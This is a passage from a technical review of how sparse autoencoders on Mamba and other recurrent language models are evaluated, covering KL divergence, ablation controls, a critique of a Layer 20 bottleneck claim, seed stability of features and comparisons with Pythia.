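Each L is the model's average loss, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. L_original is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstructions replace the activations, and L_mean is the loss when the mean activation replaces them. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they do no better than the mean.

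The score depends heavily on the recording site, as this invented example shows:

| | SAE on the residual stream | SAE on one mixer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss with the mean activation | 7.00 | 3.10 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 50% |
| Added loss | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so replacing it with a constant ruins the predictions, and even a mediocre SAE scores well by comparison. A single mixer adds only a little to the stream, so its SAE scores much lower even though it increases the loss by only a quarter as much. The score also depends on whether activations are replaced with zeros or with their mean. If using zeros raised the loss in the first column to 11, the same SAE would score 97.5%. Papers should therefore report the losses as well as the percentage.

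### Direction, averaging and units

Suppose the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and an edit changes them to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The KL divergence from the original to the edited distribution is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027 nats.

With the edited distribution first, the divergence is 0.029 nats. In bits, the two values are 0.039 and 0.042. The order makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot when an edit makes an unlikely token likely. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 10% and one other token has the remaining probability, the divergence is 0.10 nats with the original distribution first and 0.60 nats with the edited one first. *SharedSAE* puts the original first, which is a sensible default.

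For small edits, the KL grows roughly with the square of the change. Halving the edit, to (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), gives a KL of 0.007 nats, about a quarter of the full edit's 0.027.

One should compute the KL at each token and then average. Averaging the distributions first can hide the effect completely. If an edit changes (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) at one token and does the reverse at another, the average distribution stays at (0.5, 0.5), even though the KL is 1.76 nats at each token. Summing the KL over tokens instead of averaging makes the result grow with the length of the text, so an average of 0.027 nats per token becomes about 28 nats over 1,024 tokens.

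A model that has lost all information and gives every token the same probability is a useful reference point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its KL from any original distribution is at most ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats per token. An edited model can exceed this only if its predictions are both confident and wrong.

### Change and harm

Output KL measures how much an edit changes the predictions, and the change can be an improvement. In the first example, if the next token follows the original probabilities, the edit raises the average loss by 0.027 nats, which equals the KL. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the same edit lowers the average loss by 0.029 nats.

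*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that its SAE's reconstructions at k = 64 lower the next-token loss despite having a KL of 495, compared with 109 for a TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activation that don't contribute to the prediction, which moves probability towards the correct token. On this account, the KL is high because the predictions are better. However, an SAE that improves the predictions doesn't accurately reproduce what the model computes, so the KL still matters for explaining the original model.

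In the same comparison, KL and reconstruction error again rank two methods differently. RouteSAE has a higher normalised error than TopK (0.17 against 0.13) but a lower KL (83 against 109). All of these KL values are far too high to be averages in nats per token, so they are probably sums over many tokens.

### Removing one latent

To test a single latent, one can subtract its contribution from the original activation:

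x′ = x − f_i(x) d_i

Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original activation leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from the latent alone. Setting the latent to zero and inserting the whole reconstruction would mix the latent's effect with the effect of the error. Subtracting only the difference between f_i(x) and its mean is milder, and is often a better test of latents that fire on most tokens.

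The KL divergence should be averaged over only the tokens on which the latent fires, and reported with the firing rate. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000 and causes a KL divergence of 0.5 nats there, the average over all tokens is only 0.0005 nats.

A latent can be useful even if removing it produces a low KL. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* finds that KL typically stays almost flat for small changes to an activation and starts to rise steadily only for larger ones. Removing one weak latent may therefore have no visible effect, even if removing ten together would.

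A high KL needs a control, because any change of the same size might have a similar effect. The simplest control adds a vector of the same length in a random direction at the same tokens. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) helps to show that this control is weak. It moves an activation step by step towards a target and records when the output changes most sharply. The sharpest change came after an average of 41.1 steps towards another real activation, 41.5 towards an SAE's reconstruction of one and 52.5 towards a random activation.

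GPT-2 is thus more sensitive to changes that resemble real activations. A latent could change the output more than a random direction does just because its atom resembles ordinary activations, whatever it represents. A stricter control is to remove other live latents with similar activation strength. Another is to draw random directions that match the covariance of real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* uses such a baseline and finds that the errors of ordinary SAEs affect the output about as much as the baseline does.

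Neither control shows that a latent has the meaning assigned to it. Templeton and colleagues test an interpretation by checking that the concept is present when the latent fires and that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. KL divergence measures only how much the model's output changes, so one should also check which tokens became more or less likely.

### How long an edit lasts

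In an SSM, an edit at one token can affect later predictions through the recurrent state, as it can through attention in a transformer. How the edit spreads depends on where it is made. An edit to the residual stream after layer 10 changes what layers 11 onwards write to their recurrent states but leaves layer 10's state unchanged. An edit after the last layer affects only the current prediction. An edit to the recurrent state itself carries forward within the same layer. Young's test of WriteSAE makes such an edit by replacing a write with an atom.

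Suppose a number in the memory keeps 99% of its value per token. A single edit to it takes 69 tokens to fall to half its size. If later tokens all read the memory equally, the edit's effect on the output halves about every 34 tokens, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. Measuring over the first ten tokens would capture only 18% of the total effect, and capturing 90% would take about 115 tokens. In practice, some tokens read the memory more than others, so a stored name may have no effect for 200 tokens and then determine the answer to a question.

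Editing every token isn't comparable to editing one, because the changes accumulate in the SSM's state. If the state keeps 90% of its value from one token to the next, a constant edit at every token shifts it by up to ten times as much as a single edit. For small shifts, KL grows roughly with the square of the shift, so it could be 100 times as large. A latent tested at every position may therefore look much more important than one tested at a single position.

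A study should state which positions it edits and for how many tokens it tracks the effect. It should also feed the same text to the original and edited models. If each model continues from its own predictions, the two texts can diverge after one different word, and the KL will then reflect the difference in text as well as the edit.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Sunku Mohan and colleagues report the largest published KL value for Mamba, from an ablation at Layer 20 of Mamba-130M, where they say the model has an information bottleneck. They located the bottleneck with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which divides up a model's weights instead of its activations.

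Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where u_c and v_c are vectors. As in an SAE's dictionary, there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input, small networks predict the causal importance g of every part, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, and adjusts the parts and the predictions so that the model's output changes as little as possible. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0.2 may shrink to anything between 20% and 100% of its size. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a part should keep a high importance only if the model needs it for that input.

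For language models, the SPD paper suggests using KL to measure how much the output changes. Its own tests use toy models with known mechanisms, which SPD recovers. A later paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), says that nobody had yet applied SPD to a full language model, only to one layer of GPT-2 small. It adds that no application had shown that the output survives the most damaging combinations of supposedly harmless ablations. The paper introduces a method that trains against such combinations and applies it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters.

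Applying SPD to all 24 layers of Mamba-130M would therefore be a notable advance in itself. However, Sunku Mohan and colleagues report entropy, variance, effective rank, gradient size and KL divergence after ablation, but not the causal importance that SPD learns.

These statistics describe layers and parameters. The paper reports neither entropy nor output KL for its dictionary. The dictionary table lists a perplexity for each model (36.77 for the original), but this appears to be measured on the intact model. If so, the paper does not test whether Mamba still works when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations.

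### The evidence for a bottleneck at Layer 20

The table combines results from several parts of the paper. The last row compares with an accuracy of 63.5% for the intact model.

| | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Effective rank | 6.25 | 7.59 | 6.49 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.811 | 0.072 | 0.790 |
| KL after ablation | 1.0 | 813.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy after removing the layer | 33.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% |

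The high entropy at Layer 20 means that attribution is spread more evenly over the parameters there than in the adjacent layers. Its entropy of 1.19 nats corresponds to 3.3 equally important parameters, compared with 2.8 at Layer 19 and 2.5 at Layer 21. The effective rank is also highest at Layer 20. Sunku Mohan and colleagues instead interpret the high entropy as diverse information passing through a narrow set of parameters. In their conference slides, however, they state the opposite rule, that low entropy indicates a bottleneck. By that rule, the bottleneck would be in layers 22 and 23, where the entropy is 0.70.

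The slides also list a bottleneck in five sizes of Mamba, at between 83% and 90% of the model's depth. This suggests that something changes late in these models, but it doesn't show that the change limits the flow of information.

The KL of 813 would be much stronger evidence if it were clear what it measured. Neither the paper's table nor the slides give a unit, and each obvious choice causes problems:

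| Possible unit | Layer 20: 813 | Layers 19 and 21: 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | Likely tokens would need probabilities of around 10⁻³⁵³ after the ablation | Plausible |
| Nats summed over 1,024 tokens | 0.79 per token, which is plausible | 0.001 per token, which is very small |
| Multiple of some reference value | Plausible | Both layers would have to match the reference exactly |

The sum looks like the best explanation for Layer 20, but it fits the other two layers badly. An average KL of 0.001 nats limits the average shift in probability to about 2 percentage points. Yet removing Layer 19 or 21 roughly halved the model's accuracy, so it must have changed at least 30% of the predictions. Such small shifts could do that only if many predictions were nearly tied. The values of exactly 1.0 may instead come from rounding, a minimum value or normalisation.

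It is also unclear what was ablated. One table lists 813 for Layer 20, while another lists the same value for that layer's dt_proj.bias, the learned constant in the formula for Mamba's step size Δ. The second table also lists 813 as 160 times the average. If all the other values were 1.0, 813 would be 23 times the average over 24 layers, or 178 times the average over the 228 parameters that the paper sorts into groups. The second ratio is much closer to 160, so the 813 probably belongs to the one parameter and not to the whole layer.

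The original SPD can't isolate this parameter, because Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey don't decompose biases but treat them as active on every input. They note that one could include biases as an extra column of the weight matrix, but leave this for future work.

Setting dt_proj.bias to zero is also a drastic change. Mamba computes Δ as ln(1 + e^u), where u is the bias plus a contribution from the token. If the token contributes nothing, a bias of about −4.6 gives a typical Δ of 0.01, and replacing that bias with zero raises Δ to 0.69. A number in the memory with A = −1 then keeps 50% of its content per token instead of 99%, and writes become about 70 times as large.

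This would explain how the parameter can have a small gradient and a large KL, because the gradient describes the effect of a slight change and the ablation is an enormous one. It doesn't explain why Layer 20 differs from its neighbours, since the same ablation should disrupt them too. A fairer test would shift the bias by the same small amount in every layer and compare the KL per token.

### Whether Layer 20 hurts the model

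Layer 20 is the only one of the three layers whose removal raises accuracy. If the KL values are comparable, removing it also changed the output most, while the two ablations with small KL values seriously reduced accuracy. Sunku Mohan and colleagues call KL a measure of "information loss", but their results show that it can't be read that way.

The improvement is surprising because Mamba was trained on The Pile, the same dataset used for the ablation tests. If removing Layer 20 raises next-token accuracy by 13.5 points, training could have achieved the same gain by setting the layer's output weights to zero. The result needs repeating on a large sample of text, with the loss reported alongside accuracy.

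Sunku Mohan and colleagues also report that amplifying activations in Layer 20 helps. They tried 17 factors between 0.1 and 100. The best, a factor of 5, raised accuracy from 47.0% to 48.5%. But a factor of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0%, while a factor of 2 gave 47.4%. This dip has no obvious cause, which suggests that the measurements vary by several points by chance, more than the claimed gain. The baseline of 47.0% also conflicts with the 63.5% in the ablation tests, although both apparently measure next-token accuracy on The Pile.

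The paper chooses which dimensions to amplify from a table that contains a counting error. It says that 668 of the 768 dimensions passed a test of sensitivity to Δ, and the table sorts these by how much accuracy falls when each one is set to zero. The first row gives a count of 27 but lists 127 dimensions. With the correct count, the table contains all 768, so no dimension failed the test. If the team steered every listed dimension, they multiplied 535 dimensions by 5, not 435 as the paper states, and changed 90% of the vector.

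The ablation results are also hard to reconcile with each other. According to the table, setting any one of these 535 dimensions to zero lowers accuracy by at least 2%, yet ablating the Δ-sensitive dimensions as a group raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. Strong interactions between dimensions could in principle produce both results, but the paper does not demonstrate any.

In the paper's control experiment on IFEval, a test of instruction following, accuracy was 72.5% both with and without steering at Layer 20. Steering other layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%, and steering random dimensions in Layer 20 lowered it to 67%. The chosen steering didn't lower accuracy as the alternatives did, but it didn't improve it either. This conflicts with the main text, which reports IFEval as the largest improvement, at 17.5%.

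The best evidence for steering comes from other benchmarks. With steering, Mamba-130M's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at finding a fact hidden in text, from 66.7% to 76% on questions, and from 60% to 74% on Pathfinder, a visual task presented as a sequence. Two other tasks in the same table did not improve. The paper describes these as long-context tests, but the sequences had only 100 to 1,000 tokens. Steering random dimensions on the same tasks would show whether the gains depend on the choice of dimensions.

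The average improvement across all models is 8.27%. The abstract on the conference website gives this figure for five SSMs, and the full paper gives it for seven. The paper's higher figure of 23% leaves out cases in which steering did not help, so it doesn't estimate the average effect.

### The perplexity and circuit results

The paper's most dramatic effect is a 394.1% rise in perplexity, which it presents as evidence that circuits found with the SAE are necessary for recalling facts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a moderate rise in loss can produce a large percentage. The figure matches one of the nine types of fact that Sunku Mohan and colleagues tested, for which perplexity rose from 44.60 to 220.37:

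220.37 / 44.60 − 1 = 3.941, or 394.1%.

This equals an increase in loss of 1.6 nats per token. The average rise over all nine types is about 198%, half the headline figure.

It is also unclear which intervention produced this figure. In the main text, it is the result of a test of how Mamba's recurrence affects factual predictions, but in an appendix it is the result of ablating SAE features. Unless two different experiments gave identical results, at least one of these descriptions is wrong. The figure can't support the claim about SAE features until the authors clarify where it came from.

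In the appendix, Sunku Mohan and colleagues also score the circuits. To test whether a circuit is necessary, they set its activations to zero and measure how much performance falls. They also copy its activations from one input into another and measure the change in the output.

| | Necessity | Sufficiency | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits found with the SAE | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Circuits found with linear probes | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

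The causal effect appears to be the average of the other two scores (0.65 in the first row and 0.485 in the second), in which case it adds no evidence beyond them.

A necessity of 0.72 might mean that removing the circuit eliminates 72% of the model's performance on a task, and a sufficiency of 0.58 that the circuit alone retains 58%, but the paper gives no formulas to confirm this. It also doesn't give the number of dimensions in each circuit, the spread of the scores across inputs, or the scores of random circuits of the same size. Size matters because a circuit with 600 of the layer's 768 dimensions would probably score well on both measures even if its dimensions were chosen at random.

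The modest sufficiency scores could mean that Mamba's behaviour comes from many circuits working together, as Sunku Mohan and colleagues conclude, or that it depends on one compact circuit and the autoencoder found only part of it.

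## Checking whether the same features return when training is repeated

Ablating a latent measures what it does in one trained SAE. Because training starts from random weights, a second run on the same activations may learn different latents. A latent that appears in only one run can still affect the model, but it is weak evidence that the model itself has a corresponding feature.

### Matching the atoms of two dictionaries

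Latents have no fixed order, so latent 412 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 412 in another. Researchers therefore match atoms by direction, using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two atoms divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

The simplest way to match an atom is to take the nearest atom in the other dictionary. A one-to-one assignment instead gives every atom a different partner, chosen to maximize total similarity. Either way, an atom counts as recurring if its cosine with its partner reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7. This is far above chance in a high-dimensional space. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.14.

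Suppose the first run finds the earlier toy directions for French, code and dates, plus a fourth atom perpendicular to their plane. The second run finds P = (0.5, 0.87, 0), Q = (−1, 0, 0), R = (0.5, −0.87, 0) and T = (0.2, 0, 0.98). The cosines are:

| | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Dates | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fourth atom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

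The best assignment pairs the fourth atom with T and each of the other three with a partner at a similarity of 0.5, so only one of the four atoms recurs.

Yet P, Q and R span the same plane as French, code and dates. French alone takes one atom in the first run and two in the second, because P + R = (1, 0, 0). French and code together take two atoms in the first run and one in the second, because their sum is P. Both sets reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, and if single topics and pairs are equally common, both have an average L0 of 1.5 and the same L1 penalty. The loss is therefore the same for both sets, and the random start determines which one a run learns.

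### How many atoms recur in transformers

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open transformer. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing atoms both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

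Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the latent it was paired with, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, fired on fragments inside longer words. A latent's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

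Earlier results suggested that features recur more consistently. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to two different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite results on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of latents recurred, though those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and less overlap in larger dictionaries.

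The most thorough study of random seeds is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each atom, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average, about 75%, is the figure to compare with 42%. It is probably higher because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching ignored the encoder.

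They call an atom stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
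| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU gives the most reproducible atoms but explains less of the variance. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise. With an L0 of 93, it explains as much variance as TopK does with an L0 of 80, and it has a third as many unstable atoms. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because elsewhere the paper gives different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for what appears to be the same TopK setting and doesn't explain why.

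The share of unstable features also ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 46.8% in a layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents. Longer training reduced it at first, but it levelled off at about 8% in the main GPT-2 setting, even with 10 billion tokens.

### What returns when individual atoms do not

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable atoms resemble P, Q and R: the atoms differ between runs but describe the same region of activation space. They trained a classifier to identify one run's unstable atoms from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another run's atoms. Its F1 was between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with about 0.18 for labelling every atom unstable. Unstable atoms therefore occupy similar regions in different runs.

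The unstable atoms also fill fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a count of dimensions weighted by how evenly the atoms use them, is 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms fit those of other runs well. But even a random subspace of about 500 dimensions, 65% of the total, captures about 65% of a random vector's squared length. The paper gives a random baseline for its synthetic data but not for GPT-2, so it is hard to tell how much of the overlap is due to chance.

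The synthetic data contained 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Atoms for the 80 returned in nearly every run, while atoms for the 20 returned only about 25% of the time. This shows that features crowded into few dimensions are hard to recover individually, but differences in where the atoms fall within the plane cannot fully explain the low rate. Matching at a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees either way, which covers a quarter of the circle. If each run had placed 20 atoms at random in the plane, nearly every atom would have had a match in another run. Many of the learned atoms must therefore lie partly outside the plane or go unused.

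Individual unstable atoms in GPT-2 matter less to the model than stable ones. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable atoms. Removing unstable atoms did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for this difference. Automatic explanations mention a "substring" for 39% of unstable atoms and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable atoms and 32% of stable ones. So the atoms that people would most like to name are more likely to recur, at least in this transformer.

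### Seed results for recurrent models

There is much less evidence for recurrent models. Young trained his write-shaped SAEs with three seeds on a Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B. He sorted the live atoms into registers, which closely match writes the model makes, and bundles, which do not. His main run had 222 registers and 94 bundles. These counts varied by 4% to 12% across seeds, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms matched at a cosine above 0.9.

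That percentage is not comparable with the transformer results. The cut-off is higher, and the shape of the atoms makes the test stricter still. Each atom is an outer product of two vectors, so the cosine between two atoms is the product of the cosines between their corresponding vectors. If both pairs of vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the atoms have a cosine of only 0.81 and fall below the cut-off. Young does not describe the matching method or report a rate at a cut-off of 0.7.

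It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to all 2,048 atoms in the main run or only to the live ones. Most of the atoms were dead and were unlikely to match. Up to 20 atoms, or about 6% of the live ones, could have recurred if the percentage refers to all 2,048, but at most three did if it refers only to live atoms. According to an appendix, the seed also determined which 80% of the data went into training, so the runs differed in more than their starting weights.

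The counts may also be unstable. Three runs are too few to estimate their variation well. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a measured variation of 8% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 4% to 50%. Changing the settings affects the counts more than changing the seed. With JumpReLU, Young found 1,259 registers and 773 bundles. A separate test with k = 32 and 2,048 atoms at the same site found 76 registers instead of 222, and the paper gives no reason for the difference.

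This limits what one can claim about a named latent. Young calls atom 1335 a "delimiter gate" because it fires at delimiters next to numerals in lists, and labels it specific to one seed. Measurements of the effect of writing this atom into the memory remain valid, because they concern a particular direction in a particular model. But they don't show that the model has a separate unit for delimiters, or that another SAE would find one. A stable count of registers doesn't show this either, since two dictionaries can each have 222 registers without sharing any atoms.

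### Untrained models and partly random SAEs

Even a feature that recurs may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model write explanations for 100 latents per SAE and tested how well each explanation identified the tokens on which its latent fired.

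The trained and random models had similar scores, especially at larger sizes. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise. The trained and random models probably scored similarly because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn latents for single words, which are easy to explain. For example, one latent from an untrained model fired on "papers" and another on "trainers".

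Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from random ones with a simple entropy measure of how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

Heap and colleagues conclude that good average explanation scores cannot show that SAEs succeed on trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail. They also cite evidence in favour of SAEs from one-layer transformers, where explanation scores did distinguish trained models from random ones, and from chess models, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure after training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable atoms was far lower in a randomly initialised GPT-2 than in a trained model, although explanations could still score highly, so checking whether features recur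 can detect a failure that explanation scores miss.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. They froze either the encoder or the atoms at random values, or let each atom move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Their tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and they summarise the results as follows:

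| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps are a serious problem for the benchmarks, but the "partly random" models can learn a lot. With frozen atoms, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, which is what explanation scores measure. The looser constraint allows even more learning, because an atom that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6. The explained variance of 0.79 appears to come from this version.

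Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. These results show that recovery is possible, but also that explained variance is not evidence of it.

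Comparing an SAE with simple baselines tests whether it is worth using. One baseline is a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with labels for one concept. The labels give the probe an advantage, so an SAE that comes close without them may still be useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to label. The comparison is fair for practical tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues (2025) and Wu and colleagues (2025) for cases in which SAEs underperformed.

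Few of these controls exist for recurrent models. The last two in the table come from Young's test, which replaces one of the model's writes with an atom and measures the output KL. An atom beats deletion if this KL is lower than the KL from deleting the write.

| Control | Recurrent model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several SAE seeds | Gated DeltaNet (Young) | Under 1% of atoms match above 0.9 |
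| Untrained copy of the model | Mamba on market data (Roy and colleagues) | Scores only slightly below the trained model |
| Linear classifier on raw inputs | Mamba on market data (Roy and colleagues) | Scores slightly above the SAE latents |
| Linear probes on activations | Mamba-130M (Sunku Mohan and colleagues) | Score below SAE circuits of unstated size |
| Random write with the same coefficient | Mamba-2 (Young) | Median KL of 2.32, against 0.97 for the SAE's atom |
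| Ordinary SAE on the flattened memory | Mamba-2 (Young) | Beats deleting the write in 76% of cases, against 83% for write-shaped atoms |

The last comparison gave different results on Gated DeltaNet, where the two kinds of SAE tied at about 91%, and on RWKV-7, where both did slightly worse than deleting the write. Young does not report a control with an untrained model, and Korznikov and colleagues tested their partly random SAEs only on transformers.

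### A checking procedure

For an SAE on a state-space model, the following checks would address most of these problems.

1. Train ten SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. If an atom returns in all nine other runs, one can be 95% confident that its true recurrence rate is at least 72%. With four other runs, the bound is only 47%. Young's standard SAE takes about six hours on one H100 GPU, so ten would take about 60 GPU-hours.

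2. Rescale the recurrent state before comparing atoms, because the slowly decaying numbers can otherwise dominate the cosine. The atoms (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31) have a cosine of 0.81. If the first number has five times the variance of the second, rescaling both to equal variance lowers the cosine to about 0.3.

3. Compare the matched latents on held-out documents. Two atoms can point in similar directions while their encoders fire on different tokens, so the share of firings they have in common should accompany the cosine. A second set of SAEs, trained on different documents, would show how much the atoms depend on the text.

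4. Repeat the training and matching on an untrained copy of the model. Heap and colleagues redrew each weight matrix at random with its trained mean and variance. In Mamba, doing this to the parameters that control decay could change how long the memory lasts. Shuffling their trained values among channels would preserve the overall mix of values while removing most of what the model learned about individual channels.

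5. When testing a latent's effect, use many random directions of equal size as controls, not just one. For an atom shaped like a write, each of them should also be an outer product.

6. Give an interval for every measure, resampling whole documents or latents instead of single tokens. Young's atoms beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Treating the positions as independent gives an interval of 91.6% to 93.1%, while resampling by atom doubles its width, to between 90.9% and 93.9%. Comparisons between SAEs also need the spread across seeds, which neither interval includes.

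## Comparing the features of Mamba and transformer models

Retraining an SAE on the same model changes many of its latents, which limits how closely the latents of two different models can match. Published comparisons of Mamba with a transformer range from near-total agreement to almost none, largely because they measure different things.

### Pairing latents by their activity

Cosine similarity between atoms is only useful within one model. Each model learns its own coordinates, so a vector in Mamba's residual stream has no relation to the same vector in a transformer's. Researchers instead compare when the two models' latents fire on the same text. This is easiest if both models use the same tokenizer, as Mamba and the Pythia transformers do.

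One measure is the Pearson correlation. If m_t and p_t are the activations of a Mamba latent and a Pythia latent at token t, and m̄ and p̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ (m_t − m̄)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ (m_t − m̄)² · Σ (p_t − p̄)²].

The other is the Jaccard overlap, which ignores strength:

J = (tokens on which both fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires).

The two can disagree completely, as two invented pairs of latents show on ten tokens:

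| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Tokens 6–10 | r | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, Mamba | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Pair 1, Pythia | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Pair 2, Mamba | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Pair 2, Pythia | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

The latents in pair 1 fire on the same tokens, but each fires most strongly on different ones, so their correlation is low. In pair 2, a few tiny activations greatly reduce the overlap but barely affect the correlation.

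### Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues compared a Pythia model and a Mamba model of similar size, both trained on the Pile. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 latents on the activations after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then recorded the values of all the latents on 1 million tokens of web text and found, for each Pythia latent, the highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer.

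The best match among 589,824 candidates will correlate well partly by chance, especially for latents that rarely fire. If a Pythia latent fires on only one token in the sample, and some Mamba latent fires equally strongly on that token and three others, their correlation is about 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a random SAE of the same size and sparsity. For two upper reference points, they replaced Mamba first with a Pythia trained from a different seed, and then with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

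| Pythia latents matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random SAE | Below 0.196 (with 99% probability) |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Same Pythia, SAEs trained again | 0.806 |

More than half of the Pythia latents had a match above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Individual neurons matched far worse, averaging 0.291, compared with 0.078 for their random baseline.

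Changing the model's seed lowers the average correlation by 0.081 from the highest reference, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. The second figure may be too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate matches. For over 60% of Pythia latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the Pythia model with a different seed.

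The average also depends on which model's latents one starts from. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, an older relative of RWKV-7:

| Latents of | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | – | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

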